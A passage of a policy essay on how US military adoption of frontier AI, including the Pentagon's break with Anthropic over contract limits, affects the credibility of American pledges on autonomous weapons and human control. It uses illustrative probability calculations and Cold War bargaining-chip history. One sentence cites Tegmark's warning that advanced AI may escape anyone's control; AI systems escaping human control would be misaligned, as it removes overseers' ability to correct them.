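The restrictions on Claude were tighter. While they applied, the Pentagon could not put the model in control of a fully autonomous weapon without breaching them, and a breach risked losing a tool it valued and starting a public dispute with the supplier. A government planning to build such a weapon around Claude would have been reluctant to accept those terms, so the Pentagon's acceptance was weak evidence that it had no such plan. In Fearon's terms, the Pentagon had tied its hands, though only weakly and for one supplier's product. The other restriction, on mass surveillance, offered foreign governments little because it protected only Americans.

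It is hard to call this an American signal, because Anthropic wrote the limits and Washington never presented them to anyone as a reassurance. But CSET points out that governments and companies can send signals without meaning to, and rivals may not distinguish sharply between the American state and American companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Readers who think this way could take a company's limits as partly the government's own. Even so, no outsider could confirm that the Pentagon was observing the limits.

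The Pentagon's rejection of the limits, by contrast, was public. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called it "a clear sign" that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. A day earlier, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) had warned in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that if Anthropic gave in, other states might conclude that the major powers wanted "maximum operational freedom", and progress towards a treaty could stall. Anthropic did not give in, but the Pentagon removed the limits anyway by dropping the company as a supplier, and a foreign government could draw much the same conclusion from that.

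According to War on the Rocks, a government memorandum then ordered an end to contracts with companies that restrict how the department may use their technology. That order makes it harder to dismiss the episode as a quarrel with one difficult supplier.

Some limits may have survived in OpenAI's agreement, which the company said excluded mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, asks what OpenAI could do if the government broke those terms. OpenAI said it could end the contract. Duffy notes that Anthropic had also assumed it could walk away, and had even offered to help with a smooth transition, before the government labelled it a security risk. She concludes that every safety commitment in a military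 contract depends on the government's willingness to respect it.

This is the best argument that the dispute damaged more than one contract. A promise constrains a government only if someone can penalize it for breaking that promise, and the Pentagon showed that a supplier who tries may suffer more than the department does. A court has since struck down one of the two designations, so the government faced some consequences, but few companies will want to risk a similar dispute. University of Oxford's *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026) concludes more generally that contracts cannot substitute for a proper system of governance. That counts against the Pentagon's conduct, but also against anyone who had relied on a private contract to reassure the world.

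### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example can help compare how much a rival should learn from dropped contract limits and from fast adoption, though its numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them. Suppose a rival thinks it 60% likely that Washington is committed to restraint. A committed government might still drop the limits, perhaps because it objects to companies having a veto over defence policy. Suppose the probability of dropping them is 50% for a committed government and 90% for an uncommitted one.

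Among 100 governments that match the rival's beliefs about Washington, 60 would be committed to restraint. Of those, 30 would drop the limits, as would 36 of the other 40. Only 30 of the 66 governments that drop the limits, or about 45%, would then be committed to restraint. A rival that sees Washington drop the limits should therefore lower its estimate of the chance that Washington is committed to restraint from 60% to about 45%.

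By contrast, a rival learns little from fast adoption about whether a government is committed, because almost any government with access to useful models would want them. Suppose 60 of 100 governments are committed, and that a committed government adopts fast with probability 0.9 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.95. Then 54 committed and 38 uncommitted governments adopt fast. Seeing a government adopt fast would lower the rival's estimate that it is committed only from 60% to about 59% (54 of 92).

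| What the rival sees | Probability if committed | Probability if uncommitted | New estimate that Washington is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington drops contract limits | 0.5 | 0.9 | about 45% |
| Washington keeps contract limits | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 88% |
| Washington adopts AI fast | 0.9 | 0.95 | about 59% |

A rival learns more from the removal of limits than from adoption, because the two kinds of government differ more over limits than over adoption. By the same reasoning, if Washington had kept the limits when it could have dropped them, the rival's estimate would have risen to about 88%.

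General-purpose models serve both civilian and military purposes. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that this makes it difficult to tell what another state intends by developing or deploying them. If so, foreign analysts have more reason to study the terms on which a government uses the models.

The 0.5 is easier to dispute. Many people who favour restraint would agree with the Pentagon that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces use lawful tools. If a committed government would drop the limits with probability 0.8, the rival's estimate falls only to about 57%, slightly lower than after fast adoption. So the argument depends on whether foreign governments believe the Pentagon's explanation that it was rejecting a company's veto, not human control of weapons. The Pentagon could have made that explanation more convincing by writing the same limit on autonomous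 weapons into its own public rules.

There is little direct evidence of how rivals read the episode. One commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the Pentagon's January strategy as proof that the department is determined to work at Silicon Valley speed, and the Anthropic dispute as the point when the question of boundaries became prominent. So at least some Chinese scholars are following both the US military's adoption of AI and the limits on it, but the commentary doesn't show what Xi's government believes.

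### Human control that stretches

A pledge can also lose its value while it remains in force, unchanged. Diplomats agree on a phrase such as "human control" partly because nobody has defined it. A military then adopts a tool that does more of the work leading up to a decision. Its officials look for an interpretation of the phrase that fits the new practice, and they usually find one. Other governments see what the phrase now permits and adopt the same interpretation.

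In a hypothetical example, an officer studies one proposed target for an hour and approves a strike. Later, the officer has an hour to review fifty targets ranked by a model, and eventually only a few minutes. A human decides in each case, so a spokesman could truthfully say that humans remain in control, even though the officer's judgement contributes much less than it did at first. Ball asks whether an outsourced worker ticking boxes would count as meaningful human involvement in a targeting decision, and finds little consensus.

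Kimball worries about a nuclear version of the problem, in which an algorithm could offer a president a menu of responses to a reported attack, with only minutes to choose. The president would still make the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but software would have selected the options. He calls keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but "clearly insufficient". He also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. The testimony suggests that the analysis behind launch decisions is changing while the Lima pledge stays the same, though it doesn't show that AI has a direct role in those decisions.

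The clearest American case of stretching involves the word "responsible". The Pentagon has recently explained "Responsible AI" as including "any lawful use", as Dorsey and colleagues note. "Responsible" used to imply more than obeying the law, or there would have been little need for separate principles. And the law may not explicitly require an accountable human. Ingvild Bode, who co-wrote that article, told Ball that human accountability for decisions to use lethal force is implicit in the Geneva Protocols on the conduct of war but never stated.

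Human Rights Watch says Hegseth's January strategy memorandum "apparently" removed the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Defense One (2026) finds no explicit repeal of the long-standing preference for human control, but warns that commanders could interpret "meaningful" and "control" differently, or ignore them. This more cautious reading is safer, because omitting a rule from a strategy does not cancel it. Still, the omission left commanders more room for interpretation just as the department was telling them to move faster.

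The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that the main danger is that flexible policies on the use of AI erode human judgement in ways that are hard to see and harder to reverse, even though the Pentagon's demands may cross no obvious legal line. This would be a serious problem for diplomacy because a foreign government can protest at a broken promise, but has little evidence to cite when a promise still stands but means less in practice.

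The Political Declaration had already lost its phrase about levels of human judgement in 2023, so frontier models did not create the vagueness. But they steadily add new uses that somebody will want the existing wording to cover.

### Who still wants limits at home

A negotiator who wants to offer an international restriction on a military technology must win over their own country's armed forces, and often the legislature and the companies that sell the technology. This is easier before anyone has the technology. Once units have built their routines around a tool, they lose something by accepting a limit, and the supplier has revenue to defend. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's university, describes defence, industry and finance as increasingly integrated around AI, which suggests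 how many interests a future negotiator might have to satisfy.

In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty urged states to open treaty negotiations before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice". She was speaking about weapons, but her reasoning also applies to decision support.

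The Anthropic dispute offers some evidence of dependence. Duffy recounts that before the break, a senior defence official complained to Axios that removing the company's tools would be "an enormous pain in the ass". Hegseth gave his department six months to remove them. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites reports in the *Wall Street Journal* and Axios that American forces relied on Claude for intelligence assessments and strike planning in Iran hours after Hegseth announced the ban. These are press accounts, not official confirmation. If they are right, commanders had no ready replacement and so kept using a model that their own secretary had just called a security risk.

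Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* argues that a government presses a company to change its rules only once it relies on the company's tool and cannot easily replace it. The timing fits this argument, but the Pentagon was willing to lose Claude altogether, so it was not completely dependent on that model. It seems to have come to rely on frontier models in general, and it could buy several others on terms it liked better.

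That choice of suppliers also affects which limits companies are willing to defend. Dorsey and colleagues note that in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. xAI was willing to meet the Pentagon's demands. Hiebert quotes Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University, who fears a "race to the bottom" if the best contracts go to the first company willing to cross an ethical line. Companies that might once have lobbied for common limits now have a commercial reason not to.

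Some support for limits remains, however. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) found doubters within the forces. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which wants enforceable limits set by law, reports that members of Congress, notably Elissa Slotkin, have drafted legislation to oversee military AI. Daily use may also create new supporters of limits, because people who rely on a model discover how it fails. Horowitz and Kahn think that armed forces' current aim is to learn how to use AI safely and effectively. This would favor voluntary standards on testing and training over a ban, and voluntary standards are most of what Washington has ever proposed.

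### If nobody believed the pledges anyway

Governments often hear high-minded statements from each other, so they may have discounted American declarations from the start. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses the Lima statement as "low-hanging fruit", since hardly any leader would want to let a machine decide whether to wage nuclear war. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. If neither rivals nor voters took the pledges seriously, Washington had little credibility to lose. The illustrative calculation supports this up to a point: a rival that initially thought American restraint only 10% likely would lower its estimate to about 6% after seeing the limits removed, a change too small to alter its plans.

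But governments can discount a statement without ignoring it. Patell and Guest regard diplomatic assurances as noisy evidence with some value, particularly when officials repeat them over time. They also see diplomacy as how governments negotiate and monitor more demanding commitments later, so a declaration with no immediate effect can still be useful. A government that distrusts another's statements also has more reason to watch its conduct. If the pledges were easy to make, visible limits on actual systems were among the few things that could have made them more believable.

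The objection also overlooks friendlier governments. More than fifty governments endorsed the Political Declaration, and many of them presumably began with more trust in Washington than Beijing did, so they had more trust to lose. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, treats endorsement of even a non-binding document as a sign of a state's support for limits. By that measure, these governments can judge American support for limits both from an American pledge and from any neglect of it.

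Changes of government add a subtler difficulty. Standard models of signalling assume that a state's intentions stay fixed, but Patell and Guest point out that those intentions can swing when new people take office. Foreign officials may therefore blame the Trump administration for dropping the limits and keep some trust in the United States for the future. That would reduce the damage now, but it would also make every future American promise less credible, since the next administration might reverse it as quickly as this one reversed its predecessor's.

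The strongest evidence against this view is that China still made a pledge alongside the United States. In November 2026, about eight months after the Pentagon shut out Anthropic, Xi and Trump reached the Shenzhen understanding. According to the US Treasury secretary, they agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Lost American credibility may have made the pledge worth less, even though it evidently didn't prevent it. But a state that expects little from a promise can sign it at little risk, so the agreement alone doesn't show how much either side believes the other.

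## The case that adoption gives Washington bargaining chips

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, believes China discusses AI with the United States because China is behind. While Trump was in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the two governments could have "wholesome discussions" about AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States is now. He also said keeping that lead was "of utmost importance", according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). If he is right about China's motives, putting frontier models into American forces may help diplomacy on military restraint more than it harms it.

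In this argument, military AI is a bargaining chip, a capability that a state builds or deploys partly so that it can later limit it or give it up in exchange for a concession. If American forces made no serious use of AI, a promise to limit it would be worth very little to China, which would have no reason to limit its own forces in return. If Chinese planners fear the capability, they might make concessions to restrict it. Beijing does not have to trust American intentions for this to work. A rival that expects Washington to use AI without scruple has more reason to want limits, provided it thinks Washington would keep to them.

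A model becomes a military threat only once forces have connected it to their data and trained people to use it, so a lead in the laboratory is not enough to give Washington a bargaining chip. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, treats adoption as a separate contest from the intelligence of the models, and warns that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by integrating them faster into its economy and security services. By the same logic, GenAI.mil and the agreements for classified networks add leverage that a good benchmark score does not.

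The paper also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst on Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. The analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. This is the view of one analyst, whom Anthropic chose to quote, but it expresses the kind of fear that the theory depends on.

### Trading a lead or keeping it

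Few of the many people who want the United States to lead in military AI propose to trade any of that lead away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described what the lead would be for in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would "use AI to achieve robust military superiority (the stick)", a passage the physicist Max Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars*, a critique of the plan. As the carrot, it would offer a share in the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

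According to the extract in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the democratic coalition's worst adversaries, once isolated, would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits" and avoid fighting a superior foe. The coalition would trade access to the benefits of AI but keep its military superiority, which would make refusal unattractive. That superiority is leverage the coalition could use repeatedly, not a bargaining chip, which it would have to be ready to give up.

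Amodei also wrote in early 2025 that even if China and the United States had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses and might take "a commanding lead" (quoted in ArnoldIT, *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, 2025). On that view, China could soon pull ahead militarily even after an agreement that made the two countries equal in AI.

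By January 2026 Amodei was openly sceptical of negotiation. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that democracies threatened by autocracies must ultimately "match and outclass them militarily", and gave this as Anthropic's reason for supplying defence and intelligence agencies. He doubted most kinds of international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception, because he saw no meaningful way to enforce an agreement to stop. He wanted democracies to "spend" their lead on building AI more carefully, which would not require China's agreement. He also wanted them to rule out the worst abuses at home and use that precedent to create an international taboo. This proposal depends on setting an example, so it has more in common with the worry about American credibility than with the case for bargaining chips.

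In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed the coalition again. Its members would share chips, deny them to adversaries, defend each other with AI and reject AI-powered repression. Joining would become steadily more attractive, and staying out more of a disadvantage. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards. If some never did, the coalition would still be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them.

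In September, Amodei came closer to proposing a trade. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the last of his three steps is for democratic governments to attempt coordination with authoritarian ones. He still wanted restrictions on chips, so that a slowdown would not let China overtake. Each side could in principle slow down in exchange for the other doing the same, but that would limit how fast companies develop models, and an army could keep deploying the ones it already had.

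China's state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, Chen reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, responded in a letter to the *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He allowed that the arguments for export controls and stronger defences might be sound, but thought that leading with them gained material leverage while reducing the political room to negotiate. Amodei had mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between Washington and Moscow, and Falcucci wanted him to learn from them that rivals may find it easier to agree on what they all stand to lose.

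Anthropic argues that a lead improves the terms of any agreement. In its May paper, the company calls a near-term lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states and says the prospects for engagement are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". The company sells frontier models and would benefit from controls that hold back Chinese competitors, so it has a commercial interest in this argument too.

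Other supporters of an American lead in AI give no sign of wanting to bargain with it. Trump said in September 2026 that he wanted to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, faulted the Biden administration for not acting decisively enough to "maintain and extend America's lead". *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion article, expressed hope for a "historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged Washington to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage", which the allies could pursue without offering their rival anything.

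Bessent's position is less clear. He credits the lead with getting China to negotiate, but he wants to preserve it and has not named anything that Washington might give up. Few of the people who seem to make the bargaining-chip argument, then, are committed to it in the strict sense.

### What makes a chip worth buying

For a chip to work, four things must be true:

1. The rival wants the capability limited or removed badly enough to pay for it.
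2. The rival believes that deployment will go ahead without a deal.
3. The rival believes that a deal would really end or limit the deployment.
4. Each side can see whether the other is complying.

Let D be the harm that the rival expects if it faces the capability. Let p be the probability that it faces the capability without a deal, and q the probability that it does so even with a deal, because the other government openly breaks its word or secretly cheats. A deal is then worth (p − q) × D to the rival, which should concede no more than that.

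Suppose, for illustration, that D is 100, p is 0.5 and q is 0.1. The deal is then worth 40. Rapid adoption might convince the rival that deployment is coming and raise p to 0.9, which doubles the deal's value to 80. But if adoption also makes the capability so hard to remove that q rises to 0.6, the deal is worth 30, less than before adoption. For a given level of harm, adoption strengthens Washington's bargaining position only if it raises p by more than it raises q.

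The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits probably made an American limit on military AI worth more to Beijing, because it made unrestricted use more likely. But it probably also gave Beijing a reason to doubt that such a limit would last.

### Three chips from the Cold War

American officials used the phrase "bargaining chip" so often during SALT that Bresler and Gray (1977) published an article about it, *The bargaining chip and SALT*, while the second round of talks was under way. The table compares three weapons the United States might have traded.

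| Condition | Safeguard missile defence | MIRVs (several warheads on one missile) | Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow wanted it limited | Yes | Probably, but it also wanted to catch up | Yes |
| Deployment was credible without a deal | Barely, given opposition in Congress | Yes, from 1970 | Yes, from 1983 |
| Giving it up was credible | Yes | No | Yes, on terms NATO set in 1979 |
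| Others could see compliance | Yes, by satellite | Flight tests, but not warheads inside a missile | Yes, with inspectors on site |
| Result | ABM Treaty, 1972 | No limit in SALT I | INF Treaty, 1987 |

Safeguard was Nixon's plan for anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors that would shoot down incoming warheads. It survived in the Senate in August 1969 by one vote, cast by the vice president. In the talks that began that November, Soviet negotiators eventually pressed for an agreement on missile defences alone, but the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. In May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty restricting each to two ABM sites and an interim agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. Moscow's eagerness to settle missile defences first is good evidence that it wanted Safeguard limited.

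It is less certain that Safeguard led to the treaty. By 1969 or 1970 the Soviet Union seemed to be losing enthusiasm for its own missile defence around Moscow. Congress might have denied Safeguard adequate funding anyway, and supporters saved it partly by arguing that American negotiators needed it. The historian James Cameron argues in *The Double Game* (2017) that pressure from Congress and the public was a major reason Nixon accepted the treaty, although he privately valued nuclear superiority. Washington may therefore have traded away a system it would never have finished. The tactic would still have succeeded, while giving up little, as long as Moscow believed the United States would build the system.

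The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory*, a 1982 article by a former participant in the talks, is much more dismissive. Supporters had called virtually every strategic weapon of the SALT decade a bargaining chip, he wrote, and the United States had deployed all of them in quantity. Cruise missiles, for instance, had been chips, and the Pentagon now planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range ones. He accepted missile defence as the one real exception, but found it telling that Congress and the public had strongly opposed the only chip Washington ever traded. He was arguing against funding the MX, a new land-based missile, so he had an interest in discrediting the theory. His list still counts against the idea that building a weapon usually leads to trading it.

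MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, allow one missile to strike several targets. The United States began deploying them in 1970, years ahead of the Soviet Union. That spring Washington proposed a ban on testing and deployment but made it depend on inspections inside Soviet territory, which Moscow was sure to reject. The Soviet counter-offer banned production and deployment but allowed tests, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. Satellite images showed how many silos there were, but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I froze the number of launchers but did not limit the number of warheads.

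The United States was probably never willing to trade away its MIRVs. The armed forces valued them because they multiplied American warheads without adding missiles. MIRVs also promised a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but the United States kept them even after the ABM Treaty all but removed those defences. The American lead lasted about five years. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, and by the end of the 1970s American strategists feared for their own silos. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks from the White House, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs. This is the most uncomfortable case for people who want only a lead, because Washington kept its advantage but soon lost it and faced the same weapon in Soviet hands.

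NATO's missiles in Europe came closest to being a deliberate bargaining chip. The Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe from 1983, and meanwhile to offer Moscow talks that might make them unnecessary. The talks failed, and the Soviet delegation walked out when the first missiles arrived in November 1983. Four years later Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, with each side's inspectors watching the other.

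Supporters of the tactic have a strong case here, since Moscow had refused similar terms before the American missiles were in place. But the Soviets first responded to the missiles' arrival by walking out of the talks, and they reached an agreement only after Gorbachev took power. He needed to reduce military spending and distrusted his predecessors' reliance on missiles. In autumn 1986, his demand that Reagan also limit the American space-based missile defence programme had blocked a deal, but he dropped it in February 1987. James Graham Wilson, in *The Triumph of Improvisation* (2014), attributes the end of the Cold War more to leaders who adapted and engaged with each other than to any grand strategy. The missiles and the change of leader can both help explain the agreement. Gorbachev would have had to give up the SS-20s for nothing if there had been no American missiles to trade for them,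 and under a different Soviet leader the deployment might have led only to more missiles on both sides.

### Would a lead or a tie bring China to the table?

Governments can reach some agreements without bargaining chips. In September 1971, during SALT, Washington and Moscow signed agreements on preventing accidental nuclear war and improving the hotline between them. Neither limited a weapon, and the two governments could have reached both without the rest of the talks, because each feared an accident. The discussions Bessent described in Beijing concerned best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Similarly, China might want that whether it was ahead or behind, so its willingness to discuss it is little evidence of whether it would make concessions in exchange for a limit on American forces.

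A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI reverses Bessent's logic, arguing that in a contest for powerful military technology, "the closer the game, the more sense it makes to declare a ...". If two rivals are evenly matched, cooperation can help both get transformative AI at around the same time and so preserve the balance between them. If one is far ahead, a symmetrical limit requires the leader to give up more, and the other country may suspect that the limit would keep it behind.

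SALT partly supports this, since the talks began as the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in land-based missiles. But in 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons, the two countries agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground. It seems that rivals of unequal strength can agree to stop an activity that harms both, but that a cap on forces is easier to accept when the forces are similar in size.

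Fear can also make a rival build faster. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if Washington obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The history of MIRVs suggests that China could respond by building more of its own systems. Building bargaining chips tends to cause escalation if both governments insist on equality, because each new chip on one side gives the other a reason to build a matching one before it signs an agreement. Tegmark's objection is more basic. He expects nobody to control the most advanced systems, so that "the only winners will be machines", and a state cannot trade away what it does not control. His warning concerns future AI far more capable than the models on GenAI.mil.

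### Chips that acquire supporters

Deployment raises q in the calculation above because the users and suppliers of a deployed capability tend to resist limits on it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to promote military partnerships and lighter regulation. A company that wins business by invoking a Chinese threat has little to gain from a treaty that reduces that threat. Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that it is very hard to impose any restraint on it.

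Defenders of the tactic can reply that a bargaining chip is useless without some domestic support, which makes deployment believable. If nobody at home wants a capability, the rival can wait for the legislature to cancel it, as Moscow might have done with Safeguard. Supporters are also not always strong enough to save a weapon. The missiles in Europe had been in place for four years and had backers in the armed forces and in several governments, yet the United States withdrew and destroyed them.

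Washington can also offer smaller concessions with AI than with missiles. It can either keep a missile or remove it, but it could bar a model from one task, such as choosing targets without human approval, and keep using it for everything else. Staff who use the model to draft memos would lose nothing, so most of the constituency would have no reason to object. Opposition would come from the smaller group of units and suppliers with an interest in that task. But a rival would find it harder to check a limit on one use of a general-purpose model than to check that a silo is empty.

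NATO announced the terms of a trade in the same decision that approved deploying its missiles in Europe, so Moscow knew what it could get by negotiating, and the alliance had publicly prepared its supporters for a deal. The Pentagon's announcements about GenAI.mil and the classified networks contain no comparable offer. A Chinese negotiator reading them would learn how fast the United States is adopting AI, but not which uses it would give up or what it would want in return.

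## The case that adoption and restraint are compatible

The Political Declaration sets out how states should use military AI but leaves them to decide whether to use it. On this reading, Washington can adopt frontier models in its forces at any pace and still ask others for restraint, provided it tests the models, trains the people who use them and holds commanders accountable. It does not need to offer concessions in return, because the Declaration does not call on any state to give up a capability.

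The officials who promoted the Declaration saw no conflict between it and rapid adoption. Jenkins called for both with the slogan "responsible speed". Vergun quotes Sasha Baker, then a senior Pentagon policy official, as saying in November 2023 that the Declaration built on more than a decade of departmental policy on ethical AI and autonomous weapons.

### Why other states might listen to an adopter

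Armed forces have selfish reasons to follow most of the Declaration's advice. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that the United States could lose access to bases and airspace in a host country if an autonomous weapon killed civilians there. A hostile state might provoke such an accident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded hastily. If careful testing protects American power in this way, foreign governments have reason to believe what Washington says about testing.

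Experience with military AI also makes American advice more useful. A defence ministry buying its first targeting software can learn more from a military that has used such software and found its faults than from one that has only written principles. A general who fears that the standards would put his forces at a disadvantage may worry less if the world's strongest military follows them while adopting AI quickly.

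American forces were using AI in targeting well before Washington wrote the Declaration. Just Security, citing a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that they used the Maven system in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. The governments that later endorsed the Declaration may not have known about Maven's role in that operation, but the system was publicly known, so the use of AI for targeting did not by itself deter them.

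The norm has some value even though it asks armies only to do what careful armies do anyway, because armies in a hurry skip tests and the norm commits them not to. But the compatibility argument depends on the adopter following the norm itself. Otherwise adoption doesn't make the norm more persuasive, and an army that adopts AI quickly while neglecting its own standards teaches others to do the same.

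### A new president or a new technology?

If adoption and restraint are compatible, something else must explain why Washington stopped promoting the Declaration, and the obvious candidate is the change of administration. Claude was already available on classified networks in the month of the Lima statement, so the Biden administration was adopting frontier models while it was still negotiating over norms. Horowitz and Kahn also describe rapid adoption by militaries worldwide. Adoption alone therefore cannot explain why the United States in particular became less engaged.

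On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It orders agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to their staff "without delay". It also requires that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", calls for rigorous testing, and keeps commanders accountable for lawful use.

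Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities under Biden, sees "more continuity than change" in this. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes his assessment and a separate one by Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency. Nguyen noticed that the Biden framework, unlike Trump's memorandum, had pressed for shared international norms, a difference that matters more for diplomacy. The memorandum gives the secretary of state one diplomatic task, to devise a strategy for engaging allies on the threats posed by foreign AI, and does not mention the Political Declaration.

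American rules for using AI thus changed less than American interest in spreading them, as one would expect if the new president, rather than the new technology, altered the diplomacy. But the administration that lost interest in the norms also sped up adoption and fought Anthropic over the company's limits, so both changes may have come from the same dislike of constraints.

Horowitz is more sceptical than the phrase about continuity suggests. He is a former official who defended the American approach in 2023, and he still considers it sound. He thinks the memorandum is right to emphasise human accountability, but he sees a "central credibility problem" in the gap between its words and what people believe the White House will do. He doubts that anyone trusts this administration to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

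### Directive 3000.09

The most important American rule on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, a few weeks before the State Department unveiled the Declaration. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, are exempt from this senior review. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

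The Directive bans no type of weapon. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, told Good Morning America (2026) that a new offensive autonomous weapon would face "additional technical scrutiny and additional procedural scrutiny". He thought the system worked well. The Pentagon has sometimes overstated what the Directive requires. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department said that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the Directive sets out how to approve autonomous weapons, so it cannot require a human operator for every weapon.

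Trump's memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Directive, until 3 September 2026. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read, though the Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it. Horowitz and Gallego both commented on the update with no published text to go on. Horowitz considers an update sensible because the technology has changed and the wording confuses people outside the department. Gallego fears that one written in 90 days could weaken testing and human judgement.

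A frontier model that ranks targets for an officer raises a different problem, because the Declaration covers all military AI while the Directive governs only weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers treating a whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, and concludes that this would require a new definition. Until the Pentagon adopts one, decision support falls mainly under its "Responsible AI" principles. A 2021 memorandum turned these into six tenets, including oversight, testing and monitoring. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, points out that the tenets are "not a department instruction" (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)).

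### American practice against six of the measures

The table compares six of the Declaration's measures with the main American rules and the public record in late 2026.

| Measure | Main American rule | Does the record support compatibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Directive 3000.09 | Yes, though the reviews themselves are not public |
| Senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Directive 3000.09, for autonomous weapons | On paper for weapons; no for AI across the department |
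| Testing | Directive 3000.09 and Trump's memorandum | No |
| Training against automation bias | A curriculum ordered by Trump's memorandum | Too little is public to tell |
| Auditability | A Pentagon instruction on AI-assisted software | Yes for software development; unknown for frontier models |
| Ability to deactivate | Directive 3000.09 and Trump's memorandum | Yes for the rule; practice is not public |

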